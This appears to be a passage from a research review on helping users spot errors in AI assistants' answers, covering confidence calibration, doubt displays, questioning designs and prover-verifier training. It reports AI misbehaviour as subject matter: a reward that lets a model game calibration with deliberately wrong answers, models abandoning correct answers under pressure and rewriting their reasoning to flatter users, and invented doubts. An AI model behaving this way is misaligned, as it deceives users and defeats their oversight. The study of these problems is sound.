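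Showing one step at a time is popular but may not be necessary for catching mistakes. Students using the code layout, which kept all its lines in view, found about as many faulty steps (80.1%) as those who saw the text one step at a time (79.3%). When Zhou and colleagues asked graph users whether showing one step at a time made the explanation clearer, 97% gave a neutral or positive rating, but including neutral ratings may overstate the feature's popularity. To find out whether this feature helps people catch errors, researchers would have to remove the features one at a time.

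The same applies to matching colors, which 74% to 85% of users rated neutrally or positively. They may be useful in a layout that also shows intermediate values, but in the only experiment that tested highlights by themselves, they made people worse at rejecting wrong answers. Designers should be especially careful with them, because readers who finish sooner and feel more confident probably won't notice that they are accepting more wrong answers.

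For factual questions, putting evidence on the same page has better research support than any of these visual aids, provided that the evidence is relevant and readers can tell where it came from. Plans have the least support. They may help people follow a long solution, but the steps themselves seem to work better for finding the mistake in it.

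## Does stating doubt show users where to look?

An assistant can also help readers find an error by telling them which parts of its answer it is unsure of, as in the second fence explanation. This works only if the assistant doubts its mistakes more often than its sound steps, and if readers check the doubtful parts instead of trusting the whole answer a little less. Most of the research is about doubt in a whole answer, which is easier to measure than doubt about one step.

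### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. The table describes an imaginary model that has answered 100 questions and is perfectly calibrated.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 90% |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% |
| 40% | 20 | 8 | 40% |

The model gets 74 answers right. If it had stated 74% confidence in every answer, it would still have been calibrated, but a reader could not have used its confidence to decide which answers to check. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that a model can get a perfect calibration score this way. A model that stated 99%, 95% and 90% for the same three groups would be badly calibrated, but its figures would still show a reader which answers to check first.

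Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Counting ties as half, the model in the table scores about 0.75, and a model that always stated 74% would score 0.5. Discrimination matters more than calibration for finding errors, but readers also need calibration to judge whether an answer is worth checking at all.

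Current models are not yet well calibrated. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, found that they were more confident than accurate on average. They were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so their confidence drops too little on the tasks where users most need a warning.

Even well-calibrated confidence in a whole answer may not help a reader find the mistake. If the assistant had told the farmer only that it was 60% sure of £96, without mentioning the number of posts, the farmer would have had a reason to check the sum but no idea where to start. Some models may only be able to give this general warning, because a model can learn to report low confidence on fence problems, which it often gets wrong, without learning to identify the step that goes wrong.

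### How people respond to doubt about a whole answer

People generally understand expressions of doubt. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people read statements with different expressions of uncertainty and assigned higher probabilities to the more confident expressions. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 92% with "I'm completely sure it's". These figures are rough, since each probably comes from about 25 judgments (all are multiples of four), but the differences are very large.

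The wording therefore has a strong effect whether or not it is well chosen. Park and colleagues likewise found that people reported fewer errors when the reasoning had a confident tone.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested expressions of doubt on 404 people who answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine used phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in it, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal wording had a weaker effect. These results are encouraging, but general suspicion of the engine could also have raised accuracy if enough of its answers were wrong.

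Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured discrimination directly in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They calculated the confidence of three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) from the probabilities the models assigned to possible answers, which users don't normally see. People then read each model's answer and explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The models' confidence had discrimination scores of 0.75 to 0.78, while people's estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60. The probabilities evidently contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the models' ordinary explanations conveyed little of it to readers.

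In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. The shortest gave only the answer and the level of confidence, in about nine words, and the longest had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model. People were more confident in the answer when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer. But the longest explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones: their discrimination score was 0.54 with the longest explanations and 0.57 with the shortest.

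Steyvers and colleagues had chosen the wording without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the confidence, so that "I am not sure" went with low confidence. Among these judgments, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. So in this case stated doubt helped people see which answers to distrust, rather than just lowering their trust in all of them. The evidence is indirect, however, because nobody in the experiment read a series of honestly worded explanations, and people may treat such phrases differently once they learn that the phrases are reliable.

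Knowing that an answer was doubtful also didn't help people correct it. On the multiple-choice questions, people answered after reading the model's answer, and they were no more accurate when its wording matched the model's confidence. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, when people changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% if they had kept it. The participants had no specialist knowledge, and a general statement of doubt gave them no new information about the question.

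### Doubt about particular words and steps

The results of marking the doubtful parts of an answer have been disappointing so far, although it should help more. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 people to answer two hard questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the contents of jars in two photographs. People answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice came in four forms: plain, with a fixed reminder to verify it, with doubtful words highlighted, or as an argument that implied the answer without stating it. The table shows how often people switched to the model's answer on the law school questions when it differed from their own.

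| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| Fixed reminder | 71% | 44% |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting lowered both figures by similar amounts, so it seems to have made people more reluctant to follow any advice. People in this group also gained more confidence after wrong decisions about whether to rely on the model than after right ones.

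The reminder was the only change that significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice that people followed. This is odd, since the same sentence came with every answer and could not show which ones were wrong. It may have prompted people to reread the argument. I would not rely much on this result, because it depends on two questions and did not recur with the jars.

Highlighting may have failed partly because it marked the wrong words. Bo and colleagues shaded words that the model had given a probability below about 61%, and used a darker shade below about 37%. These are next-word probabilities, so a word can score low just because a synonym would fit as well, and a false claim can score high because its phrasing is familiar. Participants learned that the colors meant uncertainty but not how the researchers had calculated it.

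In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) compared showing doubt at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight medical questions and GPT-4o-mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no sign of doubt. Others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram of the argument with a score for each part, or words shaded by their probability. Everyone could open links or search the web. The table gives the paper's statistical estimates of how often people agreed with the model.

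| Doubt shown | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% |
| One score for the answer | 76.6% | 55.1% |
| A score for each part of the argument | 82.0% | 51.9% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% |

None of the displays made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shaded words made them agree more often overall, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if they had passed a check. The single score seems to have made people slightly worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

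The diagram, by contrast, led people to check less, though it was meant to encourage checking. People who saw it opened links on about 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no expression of doubt, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. People who saw the diagram accepted wrong answers about as often as the first group, so at best they reached the same decisions with less work.

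The study can't show how accurate estimates of doubt would affect users, because Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used typical estimates without selecting accurate ones. They also calculated the estimates differently for each display, so a well-designed display might do no better than a poorly designed one if its estimates were less accurate.

A model can even invent a doubt about a correct step. In one of Steyvers and colleagues' examples, GPT-3.5 had correctly answered that two carts have the same velocity after they collide and stick together. When the researchers told it to sound unsure, it explained that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible once they are stuck together. A reader who checked this doubt would have wasted time on a sound step. Asking an assistant to mention its doubts is therefore not enough, because it can produce a plausible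 doubt on request.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately. An early attempt, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained GPT-3 on arithmetic questions labeled with a confidence based on how often the model got similar questions right. A correct answer could therefore be labeled with low confidence. In one example, 57,368 is correctly rounded to 57,400, with a confidence of 19%.

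Newer methods use reinforcement learning. The usual reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one pays as much for a lucky guess as for an answer the model has good reason to believe. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a penalty for misplaced confidence. Let $a$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $q$ be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1. The reward is

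$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

A right answer earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\left[1-(1-q)^2\right] - (1-p)q^2 = p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

This is highest when $q=p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 50% earns 0.35, and stating 100% earns only 0.20. Gross overconfidence therefore lowers the average reward much more than a small inaccuracy does.

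When the stated confidence matches the chance $p$ of being right, the average reward is $p^2$, so the reward also favors choosing the answer most likely to be right. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could lose nothing by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, while an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would lose 0.24 on average.

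The choice of penalty matters too. A common alternative uses the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. A model that has a 60% chance of being right, and reports that confidence, would earn about −0.07 on average, including the point for correctness. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, which would earn 0. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows that this kind of cheating can arise on practical datasets, and sets out conditions under which a reward prevents it.

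Damani and colleagues used their reward to train a model with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They tested the model on these questions and on six other datasets. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were correct.

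| Test and training reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Other datasets, correctness only | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Other datasets, correctness and confidence | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

When the model was trained only for correctness, its stated confidence didn't help users tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Training with the new reward made its stated confidence somewhat useful for this, with almost no loss of accuracy. Prompting the model trained for correctness to analyze its uncertainty reduced its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement must come from training with the new reward.

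Discrimination improved less than calibration. On HotpotQA, the new reward's stated confidence discriminated slightly worse than the probability the correctness-trained model assigned to the words of its answer (0.72), although that probability was badly calibrated. The missing paragraphs in HotpotQA are also an unusually visible reason for doubt. On mathematics, the model trained with the new reward scored 0.67 for discrimination, while a separate model trained to judge the answers scored 0.78. On unfamiliar datasets, the calibration error was still large, at 0.21.

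Damani and colleagues did not test whether the stated confidence helped people. Their model writes an analysis of its uncertainty before giving its confidence as a number, and this analysis might tell a reader where to look. But the reward depends only on the answer and the number, so the model is not penalized for naming the wrong step as doubtful if its overall confidence is right.

Later work has begun to separate these kinds of confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) trains a model using its stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This is closer to what a reader needs, although confidence in a whole chain of reasoning doesn't identify the bad step. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) argues that putting confidence into the text has drawbacks for training and proposes obtaining it separately. That could produce better confidence estimates, but an assistant would still have to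 present them in a form readers could use.

### Training for the effect on a listener

Two earlier methods were based on the reader's reaction. In *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024), a model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as the listener, accepted or rejected each response from its wording alone, with the answer hidden. Training ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected highest, right answers that it rejected lower, and wrong answers that it accepted lowest.

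The researchers then asked people to accept or reject answers from before and after training, leaving out questions whose answers people already knew. The share of wrong answers they accepted fell from 76% (32 of 42) to 41% (17 of 41), while the share of right answers they accepted hardly changed, from 84% to 81%. This is a clear improvement in people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a much better result than any display of doubt achieved.

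However, only five people took part. They were told that accepting a wrong answer was worse than rejecting a right one, and they were not allowed to look anything up, so they had little besides tone to judge by. Some of the improvement may also come from the model declining to answer, since people can reject "I don't know" without help. In a separate automatic test, the model declined to answer about a quarter of the questions.

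The method also teaches a model to sound convincing when its confidence is high. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, the trained model answered December with 100% confidence and gave the rationale "Pearl Harbor. Duh." The answer is correct and the confidence is suitable, but the rationale contains nothing to check. A reader who relies on tone will be badly misled when the model is confidently wrong.

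Band and colleagues studied longer answers, in which each claim may deserve a different level of confidence. They call a text linguistically calibrated if it lets readers make calibrated predictions about related questions. They had a model write several paragraphs on the same topic, then used another model to combine them into one paragraph that expressed more confidence in claims that appeared more often. They trained their model to imitate such paragraphs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A simulated reader used each paragraph to estimate the probability of possible answers to a question, and the reward was higher when the reader gave the true answer a higher probability.

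In tests, readers were told to ignore what they already knew. Their predictions were about as accurate as with a model trained only to be factual, and better calibrated. The method also worked on biographies, a task the model had not been trained on. For example, a paragraph about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne included one claim about his career with 75% confidence, another with 50%, and uncertainty about whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. Byrne was born in South Africa, so a reader who looked up his birthplace because of the stated doubt would have found the error.

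Of these methods, this one comes closest to showing readers where to look in ordinary prose. But the human test measured predictions about answers, not whether people found false claims or chose the right ones to check. Band and colleagues also note that their models made a larger share of less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A model can therefore be well calibrated partly because its claims are less precise.

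### Two hundred steps and time for twenty

Saying which steps are doubtful helps most when an explanation is too long to check in full. Suppose a solution has 200 steps, one of which is wrong, and the reader has time to check 20 and will recognize the error on reaching it. A reader who picks 20 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the error. If the assistant ranks the steps by how much it doubts them, and the wrong step has a 60% chance of being in the top 20, checking those 20 raises the reader's chance to 60%.

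In the other 40% of cases, the reader checks the most doubtful steps, finds nothing wrong and may trust the solution more than before. Some extra trust is reasonable. Suppose that half of all solutions contain one error and the rest contain none. If 20 checks find nothing, the chance of an error falls from 50% to about 47% when the steps were chosen at random, and to about 29% when they were chosen using the ranking. But the reader may treat 29% as if it were close to zero.

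The advantage also shrinks if readers don't recognize every error. A reader who recognizes only half of the errors in the steps they check will find 30% of errors with the ranking and 5% without it. Real readers don't choose steps at random, and an experienced engineer may already know which parts of a calculation tend to go wrong. A ranking that leads readers to the error 15% of the time would beat random checking but could draw the engineer away from better places to look. An experiment should therefore compare ranked doubts with readers' own choices, and record what happens when the error is outside the marked steps.

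All of this requires a model whose doubt is higher for its mistakes than for its sound steps. If it is equally confident in both, the top 20 will contain the error 10% of the time, no better than chance, and changing the colors or the wording cannot help. Zhu and colleagues' selective hedging failed for this reason. Such a model can still correctly report its average accuracy, but the reader will need another reason to question a particular step, such as a source that contradicts it or an objection of their own.

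## Can a conversation be designed to draw out the user's objections?

People sometimes suspect that an answer is wrong and accept it anyway. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people an assistant's recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a trip. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. The researchers later explained each fault and asked whether the person had noticed it. In 84 of 360 cases, people said they had suspected a problem without identifying it. They had kept the faulty paragraph in 90% of those cases and named the fault in about 1%. Some of them may have reported a suspicion only in hindsight, but a vague suspicion seems to help little unless something leads the person to turn it into an objection.

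An assistant can help draw out the user's objections by asking a question, holding back its answer or arguing the other side. These approaches take very different amounts of work from the user.

### Answering before the assistant does

Cognitive forcing designs try to make people think before they accept a recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three of them on 199 people, who picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's suggestion. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third they saw it only if they clicked a button. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

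| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient picked, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient picked, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient picked | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing helped people resist wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those meals than people with no AI. The table doesn't directly show accuracy when the AI was right, but since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, we can infer that it fell from about 72% to 67%. People therefore became better at telling good suggestions from bad ones, but the AI was right so often that their overall accuracy hardly changed.

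The evidence only partly supports Buçinca and colleagues' report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64), but they did not report significantly less trust in the system or desire to use it often.

The researchers also found that forcing helped people with a high "need for cognition" (those who enjoy effortful thinking) more than others. When the AI was wrong, their rate of choosing the best ingredient and replacement rose from 2% to 11%, while the others' rose from 3% to 6%. But both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%), so the difference in benefit depends on the measure. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations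 in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people with a low need for cognition.

Answering first is also a lot to ask of someone who came to the assistant because they couldn't solve the problem or didn't want to. And it doesn't help when the user and the assistant make the same mistake, as might happen with the farmer's fence posts.

### Asking instead of telling

Answering a question about a single step takes less work. In the fence example, the assistant could replace "there are as many posts as gaps" with "how many posts would a 10-metre fence need?" The farmer would then have to work out the key point instead of accepting it without checking.

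In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) had 204 people judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. People were better at recognizing flawed statements when an AI turned its explanation into a question than when it simply explained or gave no feedback. According to an MIT Media Lab project page, the questions also made people more inclined to check other sources.

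However, the AI in this experiment was always right, and the flaws were in the statements, not in its reasoning. The result shows that a system can lead a person to a flaw when it has correct information about where the flaw is. An assistant with an undetected mistake in its reasoning may ask about a sound step, or ask a question that assumes the mistake is correct.

The assistant can ask more general questions without knowing where its error is. *Questions* (2025) proposes a taxonomy of them, inspired by Socratic questioning, for a "reflection machine" that questions decision-makers. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested two such questions on 214 people. Participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group chose a step in the plan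 and identified what the AI had assumed, either from a list or in their own words. Another chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

The group that was asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors. It missed significantly fewer than the "what if" group, but not significantly fewer than the group that had no questions, so the experiment doesn't establish that either question is better than none. Participants rated the "what if" question as more helpful, although that group missed the most errors.

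Ghosh and colleagues' two sets of results also conflict. In the raw results, the assumptions group gave more accurate feedback than the group with no questions, and people did worse on the tasks with errors. A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite in both cases. Swapped codes for accurate and inaccurate feedback in that analysis could explain both reversals, but this is a guess. It would be unwise to rely on the experiment until someone has checked.

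### A specific check and an empty invitation

Suppose someone shows an assistant a drawing of a floor, 10 feet by 8 feet, and asks how many square tiles it needs. The drawing marks 6 inches from the edge of a tile to its center, but the assistant takes this to be the tile's full width. It might reply:

> You will need 320 tiles. Let me know if anything looks wrong.

Or it might reply:

> You will need 320 tiles if each one is 6 inches wide. In your drawing, is 6 inches the full width of a tile, or the distance from its edge to its center?

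The user will probably answer the first reply with "thanks". To object, they would have to suspect an error, work out where it might be, and decide that it was worth mentioning. If the user doesn't object, the assistant can't tell whether they checked the answer or just stopped reading.

After the second reply, the user looks at the drawing and answers that 6 inches is the distance to the center. The tiles are therefore a foot wide, and the floor needs 80. The user corrects the assistant without suspecting a mistake, because the assistant asked for a fact rather than criticism. The question was also a good one because the user can answer it in seconds from the drawing, and the reply changes the number of tiles needed.

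The assistant still had to ask about the right thing. If it had asked whether the user preferred matte or glossy tiles, the user might have felt well looked after and ordered 320. Zheng and colleagues tested something similar. Half of their participants answered two questions about their preferences before the assistant made a recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away.

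| | No questions | Preference questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more willing to accept both kinds of recommendation, by similar amounts. Some of this was reasonable, because the recommendations now matched their preferences. But people who had answered questions accepted 60% of the recommendations that had a fault in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere. In one scenario, the assistant could ask whether users wanted to install a smart lock themselves, then recommend a suitable lock that would arrive after the deadline. People apparently felt that the installation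 was settled because they had discussed it.

So a question can discourage checking as well as prompt it. The tile question came with the answer and pointed the user to a fact the answer depended on. The preference questions came before the recommendation, and the user's replies gave no evidence about whether it met the requirements.

### Evidence and argument without a verdict

An assistant could also leave the choice of answer to the user. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two friends who both have good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest. Miller argues that decision tools should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI. He reasons that people fixate on a recommendation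 once they have seen it, whereas experts naturally compare several possibilities.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version that uses "weight of evidence". In its standard form, the weight that a piece of evidence $e$ gives to a hypothesis $h$ is

$$W = \log\frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)}.$$

A symptom that appears in 60% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without it has a positive weight, which means it is evidence for the disease. A symptom that appears in 10% of patients with the disease and 40% of those without it has a negative weight and is evidence against it. In experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this kind of evidence than with a recommendation or with only an explanation. They also relied on the AI less, but rejected slightly more good advice than people who saw a recommendation.

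This approach seems better suited to problems with a few rival answers, such as a diagnosis, than to tasks like counting tiles. It also depends on sound evidence, and figures calculated from data are more likely to be sound than a chatbot's arguments. When Palod and colleagues gave people a language model's arguments for and against each answer, the improvement was so small that it could have been due to chance. The approach also means more work for the user, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that people may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

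*AI Should Challenge, Not Obey* (2024) argues that AI should sometimes act as a "provocateur", which criticizes a person's work instead of completing it. *It makes you think* (2025) tried this with 24 people drawing up shortlists. The system suggested factors for judging the candidates, then criticized its suggestions and offered alternatives. The study found signs of critical thinking in what people said and did. Their experience depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew, whether they could act on the criticism, and how responsible they felt for the result. The study didn't measure the size of the effect, so it can't show whether people rejected more bad suggestions.

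Another problem with a devil's advocate, which argues against an answer whether or not it is wrong, is that a model can usually find a plausible objection to a correct answer, as GPT-3.5 did when it invented a doubt about two carts stuck together. If the objections to right and wrong answers sound equally good, the user can't learn anything from the mere existence of an objection, so it has to contain something the user can test.

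In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma and Zheng (2024) describe a more structured argument. The person and the AI each give an opinion on separate aspects of a case, discuss where they differ, and then update their decisions. A language model handles the conversation, while a specialized model supplies the predictions. In an exploratory test on graduate admissions, people made better decisions and relied on the AI more appropriately than they did with a conventional assistant that explained its recommendations. Breaking up the case may help because someone who only feels that a recommendation is wrong can discover that they disagree about, say, the weight given to grades. But they must first form an opinion on every aspect, which few people will want to do for a routine question.

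### What the assistant does with an objection

Drawing out objections helps only if the assistant responds to them sensibly. In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) tested eight models on multiple-choice questions about medicine, logic, common sense and academic subjects. They took questions on which a model disagreed with another model, and presented the other model's answer as a user's challenge. The original answer was right in about half of the cases, and the challenge was right in the rest. The table gives averages for the eight models.

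| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer for the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Formal challenge, answer only | 16.4% | 31.7% |
| Formal challenge, full reasoning | 45.2% | 66.4% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 42.5% | 64.5% |
| "The answer should be C." | 75.7% | 92.9% |
| Both answers side by side, model as judge | 31.1% | 55.7% |

The models always gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, so the merits had some influence. But a blunt, unsupported assertion swayed them more than a complete argument did. They were best at telling right answers from wrong ones when they compared the two as a judge, without a user pressing for either. Kim and Khashabi therefore suggest that users open a new session and ask the model to compare the two answers.

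Whether objections improve the final answers depends on how many of them are sound. If a user raises $s$ sound objections and $u$ mistaken ones, and the assistant gives way to them at rates $f_s$ and $f_u$, the number of right answers changes by

$$s f_s - u f_u.$$

Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right, and a user correctly challenges 6 of the 10 wrong answers but also challenges 15 of the right ones. If the user says "the answer should be C" each time, and the rates in the table apply, the assistant will correct about 6 wrong answers and abandon about 11 right ones, leaving roughly 84 right. Even with side-by-side comparison, about 89 will be right, slightly fewer than if the user had said nothing. An assistant that changed its answer only when the objection was sound would finish with 96.

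Any design that encourages people to object will probably encourage mistaken objections too, which is a serious problem if the model gives way to them. The model's new explanation may also make the error harder to notice. Kim and Khashabi observed that models seldom apologized when they gave way. Instead, the models distorted or dropped their original reasoning to fit the user's answer, so a user who was wrong would get a fluent argument for their own mistake.

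The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact rates are unlikely to hold for current assistants. The challenges also came from other models, not from real users. But teaching an assistant simply to stand firm would not be an improvement. When Liu and colleagues told their assistant to defend its errors, it talked some hesitant users out of correct objections.

### Training a model to tell good criticism from bad

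An assistant needs to keep its right answers and give up its wrong ones without knowing in advance which are which. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents a training method for this called the Critic-Discernment Game.

A model called the prover first solves a mathematics problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out the mistake without correcting it. If the answer is right, a misleading critic makes up a mistake and tries to talk the prover out of its answer. The prover doesn't know which critic it is facing, and must decide whether to revise. Let $a_1$ be 1 if its first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $a_2$ be the same for its final answer. The prover's reward simplifies to

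$$R = a_2 + \eta a_1,$$

where $\eta$ is a bonus for being right the first time. The helpful critic earns a reward when a wrong answer becomes right, and the misleading critic when a right answer becomes wrong. Nothing in the prover's reward mentions stubbornness or flexibility. It has to learn when to use each because both critics are trying to change its mind, and the researchers train the critics to get better at it.

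Wang and colleagues played two rounds of the game with an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, training each role on its successful attempts. The prover's accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 49.4% to 51.7%, but its score for judging whether a given step in a solution was correct rose from 55.4% to 67.5%. Ordinary training on the model's own correct solutions improved its mathematics about as much but helped less with finding faulty steps.

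The researchers also trained provers with only one kind of critic. When these models rechecked their MATH500 answers, the one trained with only misleading critics lost 3.0 percentage points of accuracy, and the one trained with only helpful critics lost 0.5. The prover trained with both gained 1.4. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained with only one kind of critic learns to ignore criticism or to depend on it. This is plausible, but the evidence is mixed, because both single-critic models did slightly better than the original model at rechecking the easier GSM8K problems.

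Training raised the prover's success rate against a misleading critic from the first round from 24.0% to 56.3%, but the prover still gave up a right answer in more than four cases out of ten. The game also requires problems with known answers, and all of its critics are models. Nobody has tested whether the prover would handle a sincere but mistaken user better, especially one who just says the answer should be C. Even so, the method rewards the behavior that Kim and Khashabi found lacking, and developers could add challenges written by real users.

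### Whether people would keep the friction

People annoyed by an assistant's questions might switch them off or choose another assistant. None of these experiments measured that, because participants had to use whatever design they were given. The ratings collected by Buçinca and colleagues suggest the annoyance may be modest, but their participants were paid and spent about 15 minutes on the task. Someone who uses an assistant all day might be less patient.

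What people say they want is a poor guide to how these conversations should be designed. When Miller described Bluster and Prudence at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but stating a preference for Prudence at a talk takes no effort. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) cites a study in which people preferred more automated help because it was easier, even though it had less cognitive benefit. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people found that the preference questions were useful and took little effort, and they were more satisfied with the assistant that asked them. A company that chose designs by user satisfaction might therefore pick questions that reduce checking, which would add to the commercial pressure towards agreeable answers.

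The case for friction is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm and somebody is responsible for them. A hospital can require its doctors to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's, even if they dislike doing so. Miller recommends evaluative AI for important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to consider. Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* recommends putting questions beside an AI's output. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and tells designers to test them with their actual users.

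For everyday use, an assistant could ask fewer questions and choose them better. The imaginary calibrated model in the previous section made 26 errors in 100 answers, and 12 of them were among the 20 answers in which it had least confidence. Asking the user to check only those 20 would interrupt them a fifth as often as asking every time, and would still cover nearly half of the errors. Some checks would miss the mistake, and a model with poor discrimination would often interrupt the user over correct answers. But a person about to pay for 320 tiles has a good reason to answer a question about the tiles' width, and might not mind being asked.

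## Can a model be trained to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify?

Many of an assistant's solutions contain no step that a user could easily check. Developers might change this by training the assistant to write for a weaker model that tries to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. Kirchner and colleagues tried this in 2024, starting this line of work on language models. Later researchers have tried to reduce the resulting loss of accuracy, or have replaced the weaker model with checks that a program can run.

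### A proof from an untrusted source

The method comes from interactive proofs in computer science, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker but trusted verifier. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a training game between two neural networks. The verifier tries to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover tries to make it answer yes, whether or not that is correct. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no.

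A verifier is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince it when the answer is no. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether a picture contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the location of the plus, and the verifier learned to look there. If there was no plus, the prover sent the location of the most convincing patch, but the verifier looked and answered no. Because the verifier could check the prover's messages, it could use them even though it had no reason to trust the prover.

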